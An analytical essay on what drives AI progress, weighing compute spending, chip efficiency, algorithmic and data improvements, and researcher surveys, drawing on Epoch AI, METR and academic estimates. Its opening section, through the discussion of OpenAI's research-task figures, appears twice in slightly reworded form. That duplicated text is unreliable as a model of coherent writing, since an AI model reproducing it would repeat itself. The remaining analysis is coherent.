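# Will money, technical factors and science policy set the pace of AI progress over the next twenty years?

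## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought. Most of its leading systems today are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Training consists of simple arithmetic repeated on a scale that only data centres full of specialised chips can manage. Researchers call the amount of arithmetic "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The most capable general models at a given date are called frontier models, and a few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

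These models have improved quickly. The claim is that the pace of AI progress until about 2046 will depend mainly on money, technical factors and public science policy.

Money here means everything that companies, investors and governments spend on AI, from salaries to electricity bills. A large part of it is capital expenditure (capex), the purchase of lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Technical factors are the supply of chips, electricity and data, and what researchers know about turning these into a capable model. Science policy means public decisions on research funding, the training and immigration of researchers, public computing facilities and scientific institutions. Examples include a visa rule for foreign doctoral students and the provision of a national supercomputer that universities can use.

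Other causes could matter more. AI systems might take over the research that improves AI, governments or companies might deliberately slow the work through pauses or laws, or a war or financial crash might break the trend. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow because data or energy run short, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems speed up AI research. An energy shortage would fit the claim, but an acceleration that came from AI systems' own research would count against it.

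Almost anything that changes the pace of AI does so through money or chips, so sorting causes in this way takes some care. A blockade cuts off chips, a financial crash sharply reduces investment, and a law can cap the size of a training run. If we credit only the most immediate cause, the claim will seem true whatever happens. The sensible rule is to credit whatever started the change. A fall in chip supply supports the claim if factories have hit a physical limit, but undermines it if a navy has closed the shipping lane.

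### How researchers measure progress

The traditional measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model earns a percentage score. Once the best models score close to 100%, a benchmark can show little further improvement, so researchers have to write a harder test, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. The experts whose priorities shaped the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) ranked the quality of performance measures among the field's most pressing topics.

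The research institute Epoch AI addresses the problem by combining many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Different AI systems have taken overlapping sets of tests, so a statistical model can estimate each test's difficulty and each system's ability together and put them all on one scale. The units are arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models without that feature improved by 6 points a year. A gain of 14 points is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

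The time horizon replaces the score with a length of time. To produce *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the non-profit testing group METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a competent newcomer to the project two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much sooner.

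In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown by a factor of about 17 a year. METR corrected an error in its method that March, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would mean a factor of eight a year. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in its own index from April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon from October 2024.

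In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the horizon data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon. Equal multiples also don't always mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

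The larger problem is at the top of the scale. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. To calibrate a long task, someone has to spend hours doing it, and in January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Epoch AI's index has also become less precise. Its 90% confidence interval is 2.8 points wide for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5.

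Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. In the full title, they add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, whose answers no program can check. Models did worse on these. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

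Figures from ordinary work support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks by themselves) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is a horizon of a few hours, compared with more than 16 hours on METR's cleaner tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the famous charts badly overstate both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. His claim about current ability is well supported, but I think his claim about speed is less settled, since OpenAI's success rate on those tasks had doubled from 23% in March.

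## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought. Most of today's leading systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Training consists of simple arithmetic, repeated so many times that it requires data centres full of specialised chips. Researchers call the amount of arithmetic "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given date, and a few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

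The claim is that the pace of AI progress up to about 2046 will depend mainly on money, technical factors and public science policy.

Money here means everything that companies, investors and governments spend on AI, from salaries to electricity bills. A large part of it is capital expenditure (capex), the purchase of lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Technical factors are the supply of chips, electricity and data, and what researchers know about turning these into a capable model. Science policy means public decisions on research funding, the training and immigration of researchers, public computing facilities and scientific institutions. Examples include a visa rule for foreign doctoral students and the provision of a national supercomputer that universities can use.

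Other causes could matter more. AI systems might take over the research that improves AI. Governments or companies might deliberately slow the work through pauses or laws. A war or a financial crash might break the trend. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow because data or energy run short, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems speed up AI research. A slowdown caused by an energy shortage would fit the claim, but an acceleration caused by AI systems' own research would count against it.

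Sorting causes this way takes care, because almost anything that changes the pace of AI does so through money or chips. A blockade cuts off chips, a crash reduces investment, and a law can cap the size of a training run. If only the immediate cause counts, the claim will seem true whatever happens. The sensible rule is to count the original cause. For example, a fall in chip supply supports the claim if factories have hit a physical limit, but undermines it if a navy has closed the shipping lane.

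### How researchers measure progress

The traditional measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model gets a percentage score. Once the best models score close to 100%, researchers have to write a harder test, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. The experts consulted for the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) ranked the quality of performance measures among the most pressing topics in the field.

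The research institute Epoch AI avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because different models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a statistical model can estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI system together. The units are arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 about 162 in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models without that feature improved by 6 points a year. Fourteen points is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

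The time horizon measures a model's ability as a length of time instead of a score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the non-profit testing group METR, uses this measure. METR's researchers pay skilled professionals to do software tasks and record how long they take. They then run an AI model on the same tasks, fit a curve that shows how its chance of success changes as the tasks get longer, and find the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a competent newcomer to the project two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much sooner.

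In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17-fold a year. METR corrected an error in its method that March, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would mean eightfold growth a year. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in its own index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon that October.

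The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the horizon data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

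The larger problem is that measurements are less reliable at the top of the scale. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. Long tasks are expensive to calibrate because people have to do them, and in January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Epoch AI's index has also become less precise. Its 90% confidence interval is 2.8 points wide for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5.

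Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to the paper's full title. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, where success is a matter of judgment. Models remain weaker at these than at coding. When the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, the staff found none of the tests useful.

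Figures from ordinary work also suggest caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks by themselves) succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a horizon of a few hours, well below the 16 hours that is the limit of what the standard test set can measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that the famous charts badly overstate both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. The evidence for his claim about current ability is strong. The evidence on speed is more mixed, since OpenAI's success rate on those tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March.

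### Effective compute and its four factors

Those are measures of output. Researchers compare inputs using effective compute, which treats a better method as if it were more hardware. In a pilot survey of forecasters, METR defined the growth in effective compute between an older model and a newer one as how many times more compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one, using the methods available when the older one was made. If the newer model used twice as much compute, and its methods needed only half as much for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

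For a single training run it breaks down like this:

**effective compute = spending × computation bought per dollar × share of time given to the training run × algorithmic efficiency**

A hypothetical company spends $100 million on computing in its first year and $200 million in its second, when newer chips do 50% more computation per dollar. The machines also have to run small experiments and serve customers, so the big training run gets only 20% of their time at first, which managers later raise to 30%. The researchers also find a way to reach the same performance with a third of the computation, which triples algorithmic efficiency.

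| Factor | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100 million | $200 million | ×2 |
| Computation per dollar | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | ×1.5 |
| Share of time for the training run | 20% | 30% | ×1.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (year 1 = 1) | 1 | 3 | ×3 |
| Effective compute | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | ×13.5 |

Unlike the other factors, the share of time has a hard limit, so a company that starts at 20% can gain at most a factor of five by increasing it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) leaves this factor out because it estimates the growth of the whole stock of computing rather than of one run. It multiplies the other three factors to get growth of roughly tenfold a year.

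Algorithmic efficiency can't be measured directly. Epoch AI infers it by comparing the rise in capabilities with the compute used for each model and working out how much of the rise better software must explain, so errors in the compute data can end up in the estimate. It is also hard to define equal performance. If two models are far apart in ability, every benchmark may be too easy for one or too hard for the other, so METR had to use a hypothetical panel of experts who judge the models' economic value.

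The equation is true by definition, which limits its use as evidence. It does not include science policy, which can only work through the four factors. A tenfold rise in effective compute also does not produce a known rise in ability. Genewein and colleagues allow for anything from linear to exponential growth in capabilities if effective compute keeps growing exponentially. The equation covers only training, but reasoning models also gain from extra compute when they answer.

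### What "set the pace" can mean

The claim that money sets the pace may mean that money accounts for most of past growth, or that much of the progress would have been lost with less of it. It may also mean that money is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits progress right now, so that more of the other inputs would help little. The same input can rank first on one of these tests and last on another.

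Suppose a company's site has an electricity connection of 100 megawatts. Five years ago its chips drew 10 megawatts. Now it has ten times as many chips of the same kind, drawing all 100. Over the same period, a university group with a $1 million public grant found a training method that quadrupled the company's algorithmic efficiency. Together, these changes have increased the company's effective compute fortyfold.

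Because the factors multiply, the usual way to divide the growth among them is by logarithms. Chips then account for 62% of the growth and the new method for 38%. Electricity accounts for none of it because the connection never changed.

The inputs can also be ranked by how much growth the company would have lost without each one. With a connection of only 10 megawatts, it could not have run more chips than it started with, and its effective compute would have grown fourfold instead of fortyfold. A freeze on chip purchases would have had the same effect, so electricity moves from last place to joint first. Without the grant, effective compute would have grown tenfold, provided that nobody else would have found the method. If a rival laboratory was a year behind, the grant brought the method forward by a year. The answer always depends on what would have replaced the missing input, which nobody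 can observe.

Electricity is the main constraint today because the power connection is full. Chips account for the largest share of past growth, but adding more of them now would achieve nothing because they would go unused. A better method would still help because it needs no extra power, though finding one takes experiments, which need chips. More generally, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it.

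For a claim about the next twenty years, the loss test comes closest to what "depends mainly on" means. Shares of past growth are easier to calculate, but they describe a period in which the constraints may have been different. There is little evidence on losses. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are a useful hint about the agents' value, but they are what researchers think they would trade, and nobody took the agents away to measure the loss. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that extra labour from AI has roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic, and that the company has not run short of compute for experiments. He adds that the shortage could still come later.

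### Why the drivers overlap

Companies use money to buy chips and hire researchers. Public policy affects the supply of both, including through immigration rules and the training of people whom companies later recruit. Technical success brings in more money, because investors fund methods that have just worked. These drivers therefore tend to rise together, and a chart of spending and capabilities both increasing cannot show which caused the other.

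METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a recent speed-up in the company's progress. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the investigators tentatively credited about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half. He argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that this compute accounts for part of the speed-up. Whether to credit the compute to money or to the AI that made it worth buying is as much a choice of definition as an empirical question. Outsiders can do little to settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

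The cleanest tests come when one driver changes for reasons unrelated to the others. If a fire closes a chip factory while investors' enthusiasm and research budgets stay the same, the pace of AI progress afterwards is evidence of how much chips matter. If a government awards research visas by lottery, comparing the laboratories that won with those that lost gives evidence about immigration policy. Such occasions are rare, and they usually show the effect of a small change over a few years, not that of a large change over twenty.

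## What has driven AI progress since 2010?

Few tests isolate the causes of AI progress, so most of the evidence about the past fifteen years comes from comparing how fast training compute grew with estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grew. Researchers know the growth in compute fairly well, but their estimates of efficiency growth are so uncertain that either money or better methods could have contributed more.

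### The growth of compute

The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which would multiply it by almost ten million in a decade. Wider samples of models give slightly lower rates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses fourfold growth a year, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 4.1-fold.

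Better chips account for part of this growth. Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is about 1.4-fold growth a year. If the computation that a dollar buys has grown at roughly that pace, then higher spending and longer training runs must account for the remaining 3.5-fold a year.

Longer training runs can't explain much of that. Suppose a developer trained for one week in 2012 and for three months in 2022. The length of its runs would have grown only 1.3-fold a year, leaving a 2.7-fold annual increase to be explained by spending. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about 22% of the growth in compute, longer runs for 16% and spending for a little over 60%. These are round numbers, but spending would still be the largest factor if computation per dollar had doubled every 15 months instead of every 24.

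The long-run rate does not hold in every year. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, capabilities recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. They rebuilt later public models and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute by 2019, which means efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year.

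Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the performance level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to classify 88% correctly halved every 20 days. Comparing individual language models can give even stranger results. OpenAI's GPT-5, released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that efficiency improves 244-million-fold a year.

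Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by fitting one equation to many models at once. They collected 231 usable language models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's score on standard collections of text. The score is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, so lower is better. They began with a known scaling law, an equation that relates the loss to the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from:

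**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless text. The constants α and β set how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow.

The equation then makes N and D count for more with each passing year, so a model from 2022 is treated as if it were larger and trained on more text than a model from 2015 with the same N and D. A computer finds the yearly growth that best fits the equation to the real models, and this growth is the estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

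After comparing about 90 versions of the equation, they found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is usually rounded to a threefold improvement a year, with a range of about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes later gains such as reasoning.

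The equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year, which is false. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out how this biases the estimates. If laboratories with weak methods compensate by using more data, the equation will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate the effect of time, which stands for better methods. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, these errors are reversed.

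The gap between two estimates of β hints that the rate of progress was overestimated. Controlled experiments that hold methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Because the estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that the rate may be about nine times too high. Applied to the whole estimate, this correction would shrink a threefold yearly improvement to about 13%. He adds that the two values could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues think the size of the models in their data explains the gap. His simulations mainly show how large the error could be. With true progress of 45% a year, the method gave 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether data and the quality of methods were positively or negatively correlated.

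Epoch AI published another estimate in December 2025, with Ho again as first author, that deals with part of this problem. It uses the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and the equation:

**capability = k × log(compute) + b**

The slope k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from Meta's Llama models. Meta trained several sizes of each generation with the same recipe, so differences within a generation should come from compute alone. The average k across three generations, with four models each, was 0.168.

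Using k, they calculated b for every other model and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year among the best ones. Getting the same improvement with old methods would take about six times as much compute (exp(0.297/0.168)), so the central estimate is that efficiency grows sixfold a year.

The range is 1-fold to 50-fold, mostly because k is uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply that efficiency grew fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Extra compute seems to help less in that generation, so matching a year's improvement in methods would take far more compute. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but they found no strong reason to exclude it.

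Other estimates do little to narrow this down. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three: a halving time of 8 months from Ho and colleagues, one of 7½ months from another group, and a guess of fourfold a year, equivalent to 6 months, from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Their agreement offers limited reassurance, because one is a guess and Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on models that companies chose to build. Epoch AI gathered the published estimates for pre-training and found error bars spanning 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

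### How the growth divides between compute and methods

The shares of the growth again come from logarithms. The logarithm of 5 is 0.70 and that of 3 is 0.48, so when compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, compute's share is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.48), or 59%. If efficiency grows sixfold, the logarithm of 6 is 0.78 and compute's share falls to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.78), or 47%.

The table adds the ends of the range and divides compute further, using Moore's law for chips. All figures are rounded.

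| Yearly growth in efficiency | Better chips | Spending and longer runs | All compute | Better methods and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (bottom of Epoch AI's range) | 22% | 78% | 100% | 0% |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues) | 13% | 47% | 59% | 41% |
| 6× (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 10% | 37% | 47% | 53% |
| 50× (top of Epoch AI's range) | 6% | 23% | 29% | 71% |

The ranking changes in the middle of the plausible range for efficiency growth. Compute as a whole ranks first if efficiency grows less than fivefold a year, but spending and longer runs rank first on their own only if it grows less than 3.5-fold. Nobody can currently tell whether growth is that slow, so these figures don't show whether money or better methods contributed more. Cheaper computation never ranks first, and it ranks last in every row except the one where methods contributed nothing.

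The 47% can be roughly checked against other figures. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and that better methods and data would have supplied about 0.3 of those units with compute held fixed. That leaves about 0.25 units, or 45%, for compute. The two percentages are consistent, but the second is not independent evidence because both calculations rely on the same slope k.

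Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each factor adds when the factors join in every possible order. They applied it to the improvement in prediction instead of the growth in effective compute, and it gave 60–95% of the credit to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to better methods. The share for better methods fell over time. It was about 41% for the improvement from a basic neural network of 2012 to an improved one of 2016, and about 13% for the improvement from an early model of the modern design in 2018 to Google DeepMind's Gopher in 2021. The simplest explanation is that developers began to spend much more on compute, since the pace of improvement in methods shows no clear slowdown after 2018.

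### Better methods or better data?

The last column of the table combines the effects of better model design and cleaner training text, either of which can let a laboratory reach the same loss with less compute. The estimates so far cannot separate the two effects.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different pairings of recipe and text, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text and the reverse. They judged the results with ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

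Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The training text used in 2019 consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, builders of public datasets were searching the whole web and training separate programs to select the text that would help a model most.

When the two changes were combined, efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would have suggested 44-fold. The combined rate is about half the threefold a year reported by Ho and colleagues. Patel and Han used small models, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which may gain more from careful data filtering because they have less capacity to spare for poor data. They also point out that, besides saving compute, many recipe changes stop large training runs from breaking down, which made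 the extra compute usable.

Millidge had reached a similar conclusion about data a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he thought real changes in algorithms had begun to contribute more. His evidence included the effort companies put into collecting and cleaning data, and the growing use of synthetic data, text that AI models generate to train other models.

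Money can affect AI progress through data, because companies buy it. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI. This spending is not counted as compute, and the improvements it produces are counted as better methods.

Some of the measured efficiency gains may come from uncounted compute. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. If researchers count only the small model's compute, that looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but developers had to train the large model first. Epoch AI left distilled models out of its December 2025 estimate for this reason.

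### How larger budgets make methods look better

Gundlach and colleagues found a more surprising way that money affects the figures in the last column. Ho and colleagues' trend implies that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues asked which inventions could together account for a gain that large.

Researchers took a small modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, replaced its parts with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move to the Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances for things the researchers did not test, the total saving stayed below a factor of 100.

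The researchers suspected that the rest came from inventions that help more as models get bigger, so they trained two designs at a series of sizes. One was the LSTM, which reads text in sequence and was the standard choice before the Transformer. The other was the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which can look at a whole passage at once. The Transformer's loss fell faster with each increase in compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers also trained a Transformer without the main changes made since 2017. Its loss fell at almost the same rate as the modern version's, so the benefit of those changes doesn't seem to depend much on scale.

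The second scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between bigger models and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. The old rule wastes little compute when training a small model, but it wastes more and more as total compute grows.

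Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the compute budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, and found a total improvement of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A laboratory with a compute budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from all the inventions of the period.

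Much of the efficiency gain appeared only when someone paid for larger runs, which affects how much of the growth should be credited to compute. On a logarithmic scale, the 20-fold gain available to the small laboratory is about 37% of the 3,360-fold gain, and the other 63% needed scale. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply growth of 2.1-fold a year in efficiency and 4.1-fold in compute, so the usual calculation credits compute with 66% of the growth. If the efficiency gains that needed scale are also credited to compute, its share rises to 87%.

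Their argument also implies that measures of progress can mislead, because they depend on the baseline. If a company took one good Transformer design and built it bigger every year, without inventing anything, its efficiency would still rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM of the same budget, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. But it would not rise at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

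### Does money really deserve the credit?

The 87% figure overstates the contribution of spending. Without the Transformer, the extra money would have bought larger LSTMs, and the 352-fold gain would never have appeared. The Transformer, in turn, would have been only a modest improvement without that spending. Because the gain required both, any division of the credit between them is arbitrary.

The size of the effect is also doubtful. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves extrapolate five powers of ten beyond the data. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so someone might still find settings that improve the LSTM's results. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of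 their work, extended to 10²³ FLOP, gave more than 20,000-fold. Still, in all of these variations the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain.

One good way to test how far AI progress depends on scale is to measure progress at a fixed target, where larger budgets cannot help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of this gain came from the switch from LSTMs. Some of it may come from programmers using chips more fully, which cuts time without cutting the number of operations. Even so, a factor of 700 is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all progress depends on scale.

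Better data is another exception to this dependence on scale, since Patel and Han found large gains from it in small models. Capabilities also improved in a recent year when training compute grew little, and scale-dependent methods cannot explain that progress.

Money may also have influenced which methods researchers looked for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the successful algorithms may favour large scale because compute was growing while researchers searched for them. Researchers who expect the same budget every year have little reason to look for a design that only helps at a thousand times the cost. They would look for ways to improve small models, and might well find some. In that case, less money would have changed the direction of research as well as slowing it, and the loss of progress would be smaller than Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply.

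Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) accepts that many past improvements worked better at scale, but treats this as only weak evidence against using past progress to predict the future. That seems about right. Money clearly drove some of what researchers count as better methods, by paying for larger runs and data, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for how much.

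### What researchers think would have been lost

Another approach is to ask the people who did the work. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers to imagine that the previous decade had gone differently, and to say how much less progress there would have been. These were the median answers:

| Imagined change | Progress lost |
|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 25% |
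| Half the funding | 35% |
| Half the work on datasets | 50% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

The losses add up to far more than 100% because progress may need several inputs at once, and losing any one of them can hold back the rest. The losses therefore don't show each input's share of the credit.

Hardware ranks first and funding fourth, but this is weak evidence against the view that money matters most, because the researchers were considering cuts of different sizes. By the end of the imagined decade, hardware costs four times as much as it really did, so a given budget buys a quarter of the computation. Halving the funding leaves half. If one halving leaves 65% of the progress, two halvings should leave 65% of 65%, or about 42%. That would be a loss of 58%, almost exactly what the researchers estimated for hardware.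 They may have thought of cheap chips and large budgets as much the same thing, and imagined a bigger cut for chips.

In the question about algorithms, progress over the decade is halved, while in the questions about funding and researchers, only an input is halved. A field with half the money still benefits from growth. If its budget doubles every year, the budget is always just one year behind where it would have been.

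The researchers' answers are also hard to reconcile with the accounting. Compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Halving the money for compute would therefore set the field back by only about three months. Less funding would also mean fewer researchers and fewer experiments. But even if this halved the growth of algorithmic efficiency on a logarithmic scale, which is quite a pessimistic assumption, the total loss over ten years would be about 23% of the growth in effective compute, compared with the 35% that researchers gave.

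The gap is much wider for hardware. A fourfold reduction in computation is equivalent to losing about six months of growth in effective compute, but the researchers thought it would have eliminated 60% of a decade's progress. Perhaps they believe that cheap computation led to discoveries not captured in the accounting, such as the finding that large neural networks work at all. If so, the accounting seriously understates hardware's contribution. They may also have been thinking of progress as something other than effective compute.

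Some respondents may also have misread the questions, a problem AI Impacts itself warns about. A respondent could easily give the percentage of progress that would remain instead of the percentage lost, or assume that hardware stops improving when the question describes only slower improvement. The medians are better evidence that researchers consider all five inputs important than that they consider any one the most important.

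Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI researchers what their own projects needed, and more of them named talent than compute. This is consistent with the accounting, in which compute supplies around half of the growth and researchers do not appear, because the accounting covers the world's largest models and most researchers don't train those. Researchers who work on small models can have plenty of chips and still be unable to find good colleagues.

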